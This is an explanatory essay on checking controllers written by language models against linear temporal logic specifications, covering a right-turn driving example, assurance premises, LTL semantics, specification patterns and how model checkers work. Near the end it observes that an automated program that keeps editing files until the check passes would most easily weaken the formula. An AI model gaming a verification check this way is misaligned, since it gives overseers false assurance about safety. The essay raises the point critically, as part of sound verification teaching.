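# Verifying controllers written by language models with linear temporal logic and model checking

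## Controllers written by language models and the argument for trusting them

A controller is the set of rules by which a vehicle, robot, machine or software agent chooses its next action. Engineers have usually written these rules by hand, but a large language model can now write them from a one-line description of a task. A technique called model checking can then determine whether every possible behaviour of the controller, in a simplified model of its surroundings, meets a requirement written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. Both LTL and model checking are decades older than language models, but the use of a language model to write the controller, and in some systems the LTL requirements too, is new.

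Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, described an early method for turning a language model's instructions into a controller that a model checker can read. A year later Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, applied the method to driving. They asked Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, for the steps to turn right at a traffic light. A second query put the answer into a fixed vocabulary, and it came to roughly this:

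1. Look at the traffic light.
2. If it is green, go straight.
3. Look for a car from the left.
4. If there is none, check for a pedestrian at the right.
5. If there is none, turn right.

A program then converted the five instructions into rules for a vehicle. These rules form a controller because they map the vehicle's observations and memory to an action. The memory holds only the number of the instruction the vehicle has reached.

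The controller receives observations as atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example "The robot is in the lab" for an indoor robot. The driving system has ten propositions, including *green traffic light*, *car from left* and *pedestrian at right*, and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.

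A run is an unending sequence of steps, each marked with the atomic propositions true at it, including the action taken. One run of the right-turn controller, picked up at instruction 2, could go like this:

{green traffic light, go straight}, {green traffic light}, {green traffic light}, {car from left, turn right}, …

Any proposition missing from a set is false at that step, so the light is no longer green by the fourth step. The 2022 method adds a final state in which the controller does nothing forever, so even a completed turn has an infinite run.

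A requirement is what people want of the system, stated in ordinary language. Texas law, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a driver at a red light turn right after stopping, waiting until it is safe to enter the intersection, and giving way to pedestrians and other traffic. A specification is the set of formulas against which the model checker examines the controller. Yang and colleagues use fifteen, including this one:

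G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right)

G means "at every step", ∨ means "or", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The run above violates the formula at its fourth step.

The last part is the environment model, a finite description of everything its designers assume the surroundings can do. For a traffic light alone, the propositions *green*, *yellow* and *red* allow eight combinations. The model includes only the three in which exactly one lamp is lit, and specifies the allowed transitions between them. A model of the whole junction adds cars and pedestrians that arrive and leave.

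### Why trials leave the question open

If a tester brings the vehicle to the junction while a car is approaching from the left, the controller stops at instruction 4. If there is a pedestrian at the right, it stops at instruction 5, so both tests pass. The fault appears only when a car arrives from the left after instruction 4 and before the turn, because instruction 5 does not include a second look to the left. A model checker found this case, and Yang and colleagues argue that human inspection could hardly have caught it. That seems too strong for a controller with five instructions, though it is easy to believe for one with fifty.

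Ten atomic propositions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at each step, or about 10¹⁵ sequences over five steps. Most of these sequences never occur on a road, but a tester has to guess which ones do. Lahiri (2026) makes the general point in *Intent Formalization* that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, while a proof covers every possible input.

Trials can still support a claim about frequency. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But people might start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them. No number of successful trials can establish that the vehicle never turns into the path of a car, because that is a claim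 about every possible run. A model checker can establish it for the controller and a model of its environment, because both are finite and all of their endless runs pass through the same finite set of states.

### Six premises

A passed check proves that every run the controller C can produce in the environment model M satisfies the formula Φ. Yang and colleagues write this as M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ. Applying this mathematical result to a vehicle on a road requires six premises.

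1. The controller that the checker examined is the one that runs.
2. The environment model includes everything relevant that the world can do.
3. The atomic propositions are true when the sensors report them, and false when the sensors do not.
4. Each formula means what its requirement means.
5. The requirements together cover what matters.
6. The checker's verdict is right.

If all six hold, the system behaves as wanted.

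Premise 1 can fail because the checker reads a translation of the controller. In the right-turn case, the language model's text was reworded, parsed and converted into a state machine before it reached NuSMV, the model checker. Yang and colleagues print a NuSMV file under the name of the right-turn controller, but its rules depend on a car from the right, while the five instructions depend on a car from the left. The file may encode another of the language model's answers. Either way, a verdict on it would not be evidence about the five instructions.

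In the environment model, omissions are more dangerous than additions. If the model allows everything that the junction can do and some things that it cannot, a pass still covers every real run, though the check may raise false alarms. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, call such a model "over-approximate". If the model leaves something out, the vehicle can fail in a run that was never checked. Yang and colleagues note that their procedure assumes that every action succeeds, so it does not cover icy roads, where an action can fail. It is also easy to make mistakes when writing the model. Their worked example describes a light that goes from red to green to yellow, but lists the transitions in the reverse order.

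Premise 3 depends on what the propositions refer to, as well as on the cameras. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson used the word "designation" for an informal description that ties a formal term to the world. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises their 1997 vocabulary. The proposition *car from left* needs a designation that specifies whether it covers a bicycle, and whether it covers a car 300 metres away. The sensors then have to detect correctly whatever the designation covers, including in rain and at night.

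Moving one pair of brackets can change a formula's meaning. The formula above is equivalent to G(¬turn right ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right)). If G applies only to the first part, as in (G ¬turn right) ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right), the formula holds for any run whose first step has no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right, whatever the vehicle does afterwards. A checker accepts both versions as input. Even the correct version differs from the Texas rule. It forbids a turn while a distant car approaches, which the law permits if entry is safe, and it omits the law's requirement to stop.

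Another formula could require the missing stop, but the closest of the fifteen requires only that whenever the light is not green, the vehicle stops at that step or a later one. A vehicle that turns on red and stops afterwards satisfies it. This could be a gap in coverage or a bad translation of "stop at a red light", depending on what the designers wanted. None of the fifteen formulas refers to speed or cyclists.

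Premise 6 is usually the safest, since model checkers are mature programs. But users still have to interpret the verdict correctly. For instance, "no violation found" is a weaker result when it comes from bounded model checking, which searches for violations only up to a chosen length.

Safety engineers set out such arguments in an assurance case, a document that breaks a claim about a system into subclaims and attaches evidence to each. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) gives a pattern for model checking with four subclaims: the model represents the system, the specification correctly formalises the property, the checker found no violation, and the verification procedure is sound. The six premises divide the first subclaim among controller, environment and sensors. They also add coverage, which the pattern leaves out because it starts from a single property that somebody has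 already chosen. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with the formula G(Alarm → F Safe), which means that whenever there is an alarm, a safe state eventually follows. In that example, the checker's output supports only the subclaim that checking found no violations, and expert opinion supports the other subclaims.

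*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) says that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in each premise and in the inference. If an engineer is 95 per cent sure of each of the six premises here, the probability that all six hold is about 74 per cent when the possible errors are independent, and can be as low as 70 per cent when they are not. If a premise is false, the vehicle may still not crash, but the passed check is no longer a good reason to think that it won't.

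### Who writes each part

In the right-turn case, the language model wrote only the controller. The environment model came from human experts or system manuals, and the formulas came from the task designer or an existing rule book. Because Llama 2 did not write the formulas, its misunderstanding of how to turn right could not affect the formula that revealed it.

Other systems also have the language model write the specification. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a framework in which the language model generates both the formal model and the LTL property. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) does something similar for farm robots. A farmer describes a mission in ordinary language. One AI agent writes the robot's plan, which counts as a controller here because it can contain branches such as "if the temperature is below 30 °C, take a CO₂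 reading". A second agent writes an LTL formula for the same mission, and the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. This approach is attractive because farmers do not write temporal logic, and few have an engineer at hand who does.

The support for premise 4 of the argument for trusting the result depends on who writes the formula. When an engineer writes it, the premise rests on a person who has read the requirement and can answer questions about it. Engineers also make mistakes, but theirs are unlikely to match the language model's, so a mistake tends to produce a counterexample that somebody investigates. When language models write both the controller and the formula, the same misreading of the requirement can enter both, and model checking then finds no mismatch.

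One of Zuzuárregui and Carpin's queries asked for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This can mean two readings taken between the trees, two of each tree, or one of each. Suppose the farmer wants two of each, but both agents settle on one of each. The plan satisfies the formula, so SPIN reports no violation, but the farmer gets only half the data. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) reports this kind of error in restaurant payment software, where the code and the emulator used to audit it shared a misreading, and calls it a "correlated-oracle failure".

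Zuzuárregui and Carpin try to reduce this danger. Their two agents at first share only the number of tasks each has found in the mission, and a model from another company acts as arbiter, judging sample runs that the formula accepts. But both agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so they can still misread the mission in the same way. Changing the provider only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often agree on the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they share a developer.

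The model checker cannot correct a formula that misstates the requirement, because the requirement is not among its inputs. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), the specification for a sorting program asks for output in increasing order, and a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "false assurance" when a checker clears an unsafe plan against a wrong formula. It also reports that machine-written formulas are grammatical far more often than they are faithful to the requirement. According to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

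Premise 5 probably weakens too. An engineer who formalises "yield to traffic" may ask whether that includes cyclists, while an automatic pipeline has only the text of the request and any context files that come with it.

Even so, many users would otherwise have no formula at all, and a plan that conflicts with an imperfect formula is at least reviewed before the robot moves. To determine which of the two is wrong, Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system checks the formula first. Once the arbiter has approved the formula, the system sends the plan back for rewriting if any conflict remains, though they concede that the arbiter may have judged wrongly.

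## Linear temporal logic and what a formula says about behaviour

In the 1970s, computer scientists usually proved a program correct by relating its final output to its input. This method does not suit an operating system, which is supposed to run indefinitely and so has no final output. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed describing such programs with a logic of tenses, adapted from a system that the logicians Rescher and Urquhart had studied. In this logic one can write, for instance, that an operating system eventually grants every request.

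In *Temporal Logic*, the computer scientist Lamport (2010) recalls thinking Pnueli's idea was another useless formalism but going to a seminar on it anyway. Pnueli's version had only two temporal operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"). According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), these two were not enough to describe programs completely, so other researchers added operators such as "next" and "until".

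### How to evaluate a formula

Every atomic proposition is an LTL formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ and φ U ψ. The other symbols are abbreviations: φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, F φ for *true* U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ.

A formula is true or false at a particular step of a run. With the steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rules are:

- An atomic proposition holds at step i if it belongs to the set at step i.
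- ¬φ holds at step i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do.
- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds at step i if φ holds at step i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, where j is i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

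A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. A controller satisfies a formula in a given environment model if every run of the controller in that model satisfies it.

The table evaluates four formulas on a run in which a vehicle meets a pedestrian, stops for two steps and then drives on forever.

| Step | True at this step | X pedestrian | F stop | G go straight | go straight U stop |
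|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go straight | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | pedestrian, go straight | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | pedestrian, stop | false | true | false | true |
| 4 | stop | false | true | false | true |
| 5 and all later steps | go straight | false | false | true | false |

The vehicle goes straight at steps 1 and 2, stops at steps 3 and 4, and goes straight forever from step 5. The formula "go straight U stop" holds at step 1 because the vehicle goes straight until it stops at step 3. It holds at step 3 because the vehicle is already stopping. It is false from step 5 on because U requires a stop to occur, and the vehicle never stops again. F stop is true at step 4, the last stop, because Pnueli counted the present as part of the future.

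Operators can be nested. G(pedestrian → F stop) holds for this run because F stop is true at steps 2 and 3, where there is a pedestrian, and the implication is true at every other step because its first part is false. The order of nesting matters. In this run, F G go straight ("from some point on, the vehicle always goes straight") is true, but G F stop ("the vehicle stops again and again, without end") is false. One of Yang and colleagues' program listings for a left turn contains G F turn left. Read literally, this requires infinitely many left turns, whereas F turn left would require only one.

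Each run satisfies either a formula or its negation, but a controller can fail both. If the vehicle turns right in some runs and waits forever in others, its controller satisfies neither F turn right nor ¬F turn right.

### Safety and liveness

A vehicle that turns right in front of a car breaks the right-turn rule at that step, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider (1985) build their definitions in *Defining Liveness* on this idea. Let α be any finite sequence of steps and β any infinite one, so that αβ is a run that begins with α.

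- P is a safety property if every run that violates P begins with some α such that αβ violates P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ satisfies P.

F stop is a liveness property, because a vehicle that has not stopped so far may still stop later. Many formulas are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Go straight U stop" combines the safety property that the vehicle only goes straight before its first stop with the liveness property that it eventually stops. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

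Specifications usually need both safety and liveness formulas. A vehicle that never moves satisfies every rule against turning at the wrong time, so only a liveness formula can require it to eventually move.

The distinction between safety and liveness also matters for tests, because a recording of a drive can prove that the vehicle broke a safety rule, but no recording can prove that it will never stop. Yang and colleagues ran their controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, in addition to model checking them, and counted how many of the recorded sequences satisfied each of five formulas. Two of the five, on stopping for pedestrians and at stop signs, are liveness properties. If a recording shows a pedestrian and ends before the vehicle has stopped, the definitions above do not determine whether the formula holds, because they apply only to endless runs.

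### Finite runs and branching time

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies a variant of LTL for runs that end. In this variant, F stop means the vehicle stops by the end of the run, so a recording that ends before the vehicle stops violates it. The last step has no successor, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. For that reason, *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) also lists a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step.

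An obvious shortcut is to make a finite run endless by adding idle steps, as the 2022 method for building controllers does with its final state. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, point out that earlier work wrongly assumed this to be harmless for every formula. One of the fifteen driving formulas is a case where it is not:

G(stop ∨ go straight ∨ turn left ∨ turn right)

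The finite run {go straight}, {turn right} satisfies this formula, since the vehicle acts at both steps. If the run continues with idle steps, the formula is false from the third step on. Alpern and Schneider instead extend a terminating program's run by repeating its final state. Doing that here would keep the formula true, but the vehicle would turn right forever.

LTL differs from computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, whereas a CTL formula is evaluated on the tree of possible futures, with A for "in every future" and E for "in at least one". For example, the CTL formula AG EF stop means that it is always possible for the vehicle to stop. The LTL formula G F stop requires the vehicle to stop again and again, even on an empty motorway.

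No LTL formula can express the CTL formula AG EF stop. A vehicle that can either drive on or stop at each step satisfies AG EF stop, and in one of its runs it drives on forever. Any LTL formula that this vehicle satisfies must hold for all its runs, including that one. A vehicle with no brakes, whose only run is to drive on forever, therefore satisfies the same LTL formula, although it violates AG EF stop. Conversely, no CTL formula can express the LTL formula F G go straight.

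People sometimes confuse LTL and CTL notation. In the sample entry of the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, a rule for a lift is labelled "LTL", but its formula has the CTL form AG(p → AF q). The mix-up is harmless here because exactly the same systems satisfy the LTL formula G(p → F q).

### Formulas that are too weak or too strong

Two formulas are semantically equivalent if exactly the same runs satisfy them. Equivalent formulas can look quite different. For left turns, the body of Yang and colleagues' paper has

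G(¬turn left ∨ (¬opposite car ∨ green left-turn light)),

once a missing final bracket is restored, while the appendix has

G((opposite car ∧ ¬green left-turn light) → ¬turn left).

Both exclude exactly the runs in which, at some step, the vehicle turns left with a car opposite and no green left-turn light.

A formula φ entails ψ if every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, and two formulas are equivalent if each entails the other. The fifteen driving formulas contain several entailments. For example, the right-turn rule forbids turning right whenever a car is coming from the left, so it entails two other formulas, one that forbids this when the light is not green and one that forbids it when there is a stop sign. This affects how one reads the scores, because a single dangerous turn on red can break three or more of the fifteen formulas at once.

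A formula φ is too weak if it allows runs that the requirement forbids, and too strong if it forbids runs that the requirement allows. If a formula ψ captured the requirement exactly, φ would be too weak if it did not entail ψ, and too strong if ψ did not entail φ. A formula can be both. Compared with the Texas law on turning at a red light, the right-turn rule is too strong because it forbids turning when the only cars are distant, and too weak because it allows turning without stopping first.

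In verification, a formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because a bad controller can pass the check and a pass produces no run to inspect. If the formula is too strong, a good controller fails and the model checker returns a counterexample, which an engineer can recognise as acceptable behaviour and use to correct the formula. A formula that is too strong can still cause problems, particularly if a program rewrites the controller after each failure and nobody reads the counterexamples. In a formula of the form "assumption → guarantee", the effect is reversed for the assumption. A stronger assumption reduces the number of runs the guarantee has to cover, so an assumption that is too strong makes the whole formula too weak.

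### Two driving rules

The following readings are not in Yang and colleagues' paper, but they follow from applying the definitions above to the printed formulas.

The formula G(pedestrian → F stop) is weaker than the instruction "stop for pedestrians", because F stop only requires the vehicle to stop eventually. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing at step 2, and the vehicle drives straight through and stops at a red light a mile later, at step 400. F stop is true at step 2 because the vehicle stops later, so the run satisfies the formula. The vehicle could even drive through ten occupied crossings, provided it stopped once after the last of them. Pnueli knew that F sets no deadline. He mentions the question of whether a system responds within milliseconds or seconds, but leaves it aside.

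A stronger version is

G(pedestrian in front → stop).

(The ten atomic propositions include pedestrians at the left, at the right and in front, but no plain *pedestrian*.) For pedestrians in front, this version entails the original, since a stop now is also an eventual stop. It is a safety property, and the run above violates it at step 2. Another of the fifteen formulas, G(go straight → ¬pedestrian in front), already rules out that run, so the full set is better than the pedestrian rule alone. But that formula does not require a stop, because a vehicle can satisfy it by turning instead of going straight.

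Even the stronger version does not cover a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to step out. It also allows the vehicle to stop on the crossing itself, because no proposition records where the vehicle is. And *stop* is the action that the controller chooses, so on a wet road the vehicle may keep moving for some distance afterwards.

The stronger version may also be too strong. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a vehicle that brakes one step after the pedestrian appears has probably done nothing wrong, but it violates the formula. One could allow a delay of one step by writing G(pedestrian in front → (stop ∨ X stop)). Then, however, a vehicle that alternates between going straight and stopping satisfies the formula while it creeps through a group of pedestrians. The formula

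G((pedestrian in front ∧ X pedestrian in front) → X stop)

rules this out, because it excuses the vehicle only at the first step at which somebody is in front.

The misreading of the right-turn rule in which G covers only the first part comes from the paper itself. The appendix has the rule as G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right), but the body has

G ¬turn right ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right).

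By the usual convention, G applies only to the shortest formula after it, just as the minus sign in −2 + 5 applies only to the 2. A clear road at step 1 is therefore enough to satisfy the formula, and if the road is not clear then, the formula forbids every right turn in the run. Two runs separate it from the version in the appendix:

- {stop}, {car from left, turn right}, {stop}, {stop}, … The vehicle turns into the path of a car. This violates the bracketed rule at step 2, but satisfies the unbracketed one, because the road was clear at step 1.
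- {car from left, stop}, {turn right}, {stop}, {stop}, … The vehicle waits for the car and then turns. This satisfies the bracketed rule and violates the unbracketed one.

Neither version entails the other, so the unbracketed formula accepts some runs it should reject and rejects some it should accept. Whether a check would expose the mistake depends on the environment model. If cars can be present at step 1, a careful controller fails the check with a counterexample like the second run, but if every run begins at an empty junction, every controller passes.

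The mistake probably never reached the model checker. Yang and colleagues' NuSMV listing has G(car from left → ¬turn right) and G(pedestrian at right → ¬turn right), which together are equivalent to the bracketed rule. Two other formulas in the appendix have an unmatched bracket, and a parser would reject them as printed.

### Specification patterns

The best-known attempt to spare people from writing raw formulas came from Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. Their opening example is a requirement for a lift: after somebody calls it to a floor, it may arrive at that floor at most twice before it opens its doors there. In LTL this becomes

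G((call ∧ F open) → ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ (¬atfloor U open))))))))))

Dwyer and colleagues thought that few engineers could write this correctly, and that few should have to. They offered a catalogue of templates instead. The user picks the pattern that matches the requirement and fills in the propositions. These are five of the eight patterns, in their simplest form:

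| Pattern | Meaning | LTL template |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never occurs | G ¬P |
| Universality | P holds throughout | G P |
| Existence | P occurs at some point | F P |
| Response | S follows every P | G(P → F S) |
| Precedence | P occurs only after S | F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P)) |

The other three limit how often something may occur or extend response and precedence to sequences of events. Each pattern also has a scope, which is the part of the run where it applies: the whole run, before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another that may never occur. The scope includes the step at which it starts but not the step at which it ends. A user who picks "absence" and "between" therefore gets a formula with these details already settled.

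To check whether the catalogue covered the specifications people write, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 of them from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They matched 511, or 92 per cent, to a pattern. The response, universality and absence patterns accounted for 80 per cent of the sample, and 80 per cent of the specifications applied to the whole run.

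The sample was not independent of the catalogue, because Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications. They wrote 139 of these after the catalogue existed, and all 139 fitted it. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula contradicted its description or made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues still counted these as matches if the intended meaning was clear and fitted a pattern. There were probably more errors, since a formula can be wrong without being obviously so, and many specifications had no description to compare with the formula.

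The survey supports the claim that a small catalogue of patterns covers most of what people want to express. Dwyer and colleagues also believed that patterns make specifications more likely to be correct, but they had only anecdotal evidence, mostly from teaching, and said that a definite answer would need experiments with people.

The driving rules suggest that templates would prevent some mistakes but not all. Fourteen of the fifteen rules fit a pattern over the whole run, with nine using universality or absence and five using response. A template would have supplied the brackets missing from the right-turn rule. It would not have improved the pedestrian rule, where the mistake is the choice of pattern. That rule is already a correct instance of the response pattern, with P as *pedestrian* and S as *stop*.

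The survey did turn up a variant that suits the case better. In 41 specifications, S had to follow P and some third event had to stay away in between. For the crossing, this gives

G(pedestrian in front → (¬enter crossing U stop)).

The vehicle may still roll towards the crossing, but it has to stop before entering. The driving system would need a new proposition, *enter crossing*, to use this formula. The formula is also slightly too strong, because it would require the vehicle to stop even if the pedestrian left before the vehicle arrived.

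## Model checking and how it decides whether every run obeys a formula

Even a small controller can have infinitely many runs, so no program can evaluate a formula on them one by one. A model checker instead searches a finite graph to decide whether every run obeys the formula. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published the first methods of this kind in 1981. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, they stress that a failed check also yields a counterexample showing the source of the problem.

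In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi treats a program and a formula as each describing a set of runs. A controller satisfies a formula if every run in the controller's set is also in the formula's set. This is equivalent to no run of the controller satisfying the formula's negation, so the checker searches for a run that does.

### A right turn with a one-step delay

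The appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper contains a NuSMV module for a right turn. If we leave out the pedestrians, the module sets the *next* action to turn right when there is no car from the left now, and to stop otherwise. The first action is *stop*. One of the formulas printed with the module is, in shortened form, G(car → ¬turn).

The following analysis is not in the paper. The printed module omits the paper's environment model, so nothing in it restricts when cars come and go. The printed code also lacks the *main* module that every NuSMV file needs, so the file Yang and colleagues ran must have contained more.

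The checker first merges the controller and the environment model into one transition system, which is a finite set of states with arrows from each state to the states that can come next. Each combined state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the controller. Here the environment has two states, car and no car, and at each step it can stay in its current state or switch to the other. The controller also has two states, stop and turn.

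| State | Car from the left? | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | stop | C, D |
| B | yes | stop | A, B |
| C | no | turn | C, D |
| D | yes | turn | A, B |

Runs start in A or B. The road is clear in A and C, and the next action from either is always a turn. A car may or may not be there when the turn happens.

Every state needs at least one outgoing arrow, because LTL describes infinite runs and the check leaves out any run that gets stuck. In the extreme case, described in lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), every run gets stuck, so the model has no infinite runs and satisfies every formula. NuSMV has a separate command, check_fsm, to find dead ends. The script that Yang and colleagues print does not call it, but the module above has no dead ends.

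**Negating the formula.** The negation of G(car → ¬turn) is F(car ∧ turn): at some step there is a car and the vehicle turns.

**Translating the negation into an automaton.** A Büchi automaton is a finite graph that processes a run one step at a time. Each arrow carries a condition on the current step, and some of the states are marked as accepting. The automaton accepts a run if some path through the graph matches the run and visits an accepting state infinitely often. For F(car ∧ turn), two states are enough:

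- *Clear* is the starting state. The automaton stays there as long as car ∧ turn is false, and moves to *violated* when it is true.
- *Violated* is accepting. The automaton stays there whatever happens next.

For longer formulas, translation programs split each operator into a part about the present and a part about the next step. For instance, φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). Each state of the automaton stands for a set of formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. The accepting states exclude paths that postpone ψ forever, which the splitting alone would allow.

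The checker negates the formula before translating it into a Büchi automaton because negation adds only one symbol to the formula. Translating the original formula and then complementing the automaton would give the same result, but complementing a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger.

The checker now combines the transition system and the automaton into a product that runs them side by side. Each state of the product is a pair such as (A, clear), and a transition exists only if both parts can take it. All eight possible pairs are reachable except (D, clear), because the automaton moves to *violated* as soon as the system enters D.

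**Searching for an accepting cycle.** An endless path through a finite graph has to repeat some states forever. The product therefore contains a violating run exactly when it has an accepting state that can be reached from the start and from itself. Here the search finds

(A, clear) → (D, violated) → (A, violated) → (D, violated) → …

Checkers can find such cycles in time proportional to the size of the graph, for example by dividing it into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another.

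The model checker removes the automaton's states from the run and returns the rest, A, D, A, D and so on, as the counterexample. The road is clear at step 1, so the controller's next action is to turn. A car arrives at step 2, and the vehicle turns in front of it.

The run already violates this formula at step 2, so the cycle does not affect the result. A counterexample to a liveness formula, such as F turn ("the vehicle eventually turns"), needs the cycle. The automaton for the negation, G ¬turn, has a single accepting state and can stay there only while the vehicle is not turning. In the product, B leads back to B, so the counterexample is a run in which a car stays at the junction forever while the vehicle waits. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. They could rule out this run with an assumption and check (G F ¬car) → F turn instead. This formula holds because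 the first clear step leads to a turn.

### Three repairs that make different claims

In the right-turn example, the controller has to choose its action one step ahead and cars come and go freely, so a car may appear whenever the controller has chosen to turn. Under these conditions, only controllers that never turn satisfy G(car → ¬turn). Rewriting the rule can't solve this, so a designer who wants a vehicle that turns has to change the timing, the environment model or the formula.

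One option is to let the controller act on the current reading, so that it turns if there is no car *now*. Only B and C remain reachable, and the formula holds. This result assumes that nothing relevant changes between the camera image and the movement of the wheels. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so the assumption may be false for a slow system. Yang and colleagues' mathematical definition of the product has this timing, because it puts the reading and the response in the same step. That may be why they report that the controller passes, even though the printed module with unrestricted cars does not.

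Restricting how cars appear can also make the check pass. Every arrow into D starts at A or C, where the road is clear. Removing all of these arrows requires the model to satisfy G(¬car → X ¬car), which means that once the road has been clear, no car ever arrives again. This is absurd for a junction, and it conflicts with the counterexample that Yang and colleagues report for an earlier controller, in which a car arrives just after the vehicle has looked.

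A more sensible restriction needs two propositions in place of *car*. Suppose that the controller reads *car in view*, the formula is G(car in junction → ¬turn), and the environment model guarantees

G(¬car in view → X ¬car in junction).

The check passes because the controller turns only if no car was in view one step earlier. The pass now depends on the camera's range and how fast people drive. With half-second steps and cars at 50 km/h, the camera must cover at least 7 metres beyond the junction. If the turn takes four seconds, that is too little, because a car could reach the vehicle mid-turn, when the vehicle can only stop in the car's path. The camera would need a range of about 56 metres to cover the whole turn.

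The designer can also keep both models unchanged and change the formula to G(car → X ¬turn), which means that whenever there is a car, the vehicle does not turn at the next step. The original module satisfies this formula, since B and D lead only to A and B. But the run A, D, A, D, … also satisfies it, so the formula permits the behaviour that the first check exposed. It requires the controller to respond to a car after one step, but does not prevent the vehicle from turning in front of the car.

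This change does not make the formula weaker in the strict sense. The run {car, stop}, {turn}, {stop}, {stop}, … satisfies the original formula, because the car has gone by the time the vehicle turns, but it violates the new one. The formula G((car ∧ X car) → X ¬turn) is weaker, since it forbids the turn only if a car has been there for two steps in a row. It also permits the dangerous run.

NuSMV would report "true" after any of these repairs. If a program keeps editing the files until the check passes, changing the formula is probably the easiest edit, and it gives the least protection.

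### The cost of a check

For a transition system of size |M| and a formula of length |φ|, the method takes time proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) credits Vardi and Wolper with this bound, and Sistla and Clarke with the proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

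The exponential factor comes from the automaton. According to *Being correct is not enough* (2021), the first stage of the translation can produce up to 2^|φ| states. This is rarely the bottleneck, because most formulas are short and the checker can take them one at a time. Checking the fifteen driving rules separately takes fifteen small searches, whereas joining them with "and" could in the worst case produce an automaton whose size is the product of the fifteen separate sizes.

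The main difficulty is usually the size of the transition system. Yang and colleagues' right-turn module has nine true-or-false variables and four actions, which gives 2⁹ × 4 = 2,048 states, few enough for a laptop to search in a moment. Each additional true-or-false variable doubles that number. Ten such vehicles, each with its own copy of the variables, have about 10³³ combined states. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem.

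SPIN, the checker that Zuzuárregui and Carpin use for farm robots, stores states individually but builds the product during the search, so it can stop at the first accepting cycle without constructing the rest. Hammer, Knapp and Merz, in *Truly On-The-Fly LTL Model Checking*, build the automaton during the search too, which can save a lot of time and memory on large formulas. SPIN also skips some orderings of independent events that don't affect whether the formula holds. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that such reductions depend on the system's structure. If all components of a protocol are interchangeable, merging states that differ only in which component does what can shrink the search by a factor that grows factorially with the number of components. If the components form a ring, the factor grows only linearly, and without symmetry there is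 no saving.

NuSMV uses symbolic model checking, which works on whole sets of states at once by representing each set as a formula. In the right-turn module, the formula *action = stop* represents 512 states. NuSMV starts from the set of initial states and repeatedly computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, until no new states appear. In the four-state example, the initial set is {A, B} and one step adds C and D, so the computation ends because all four states have been reached.

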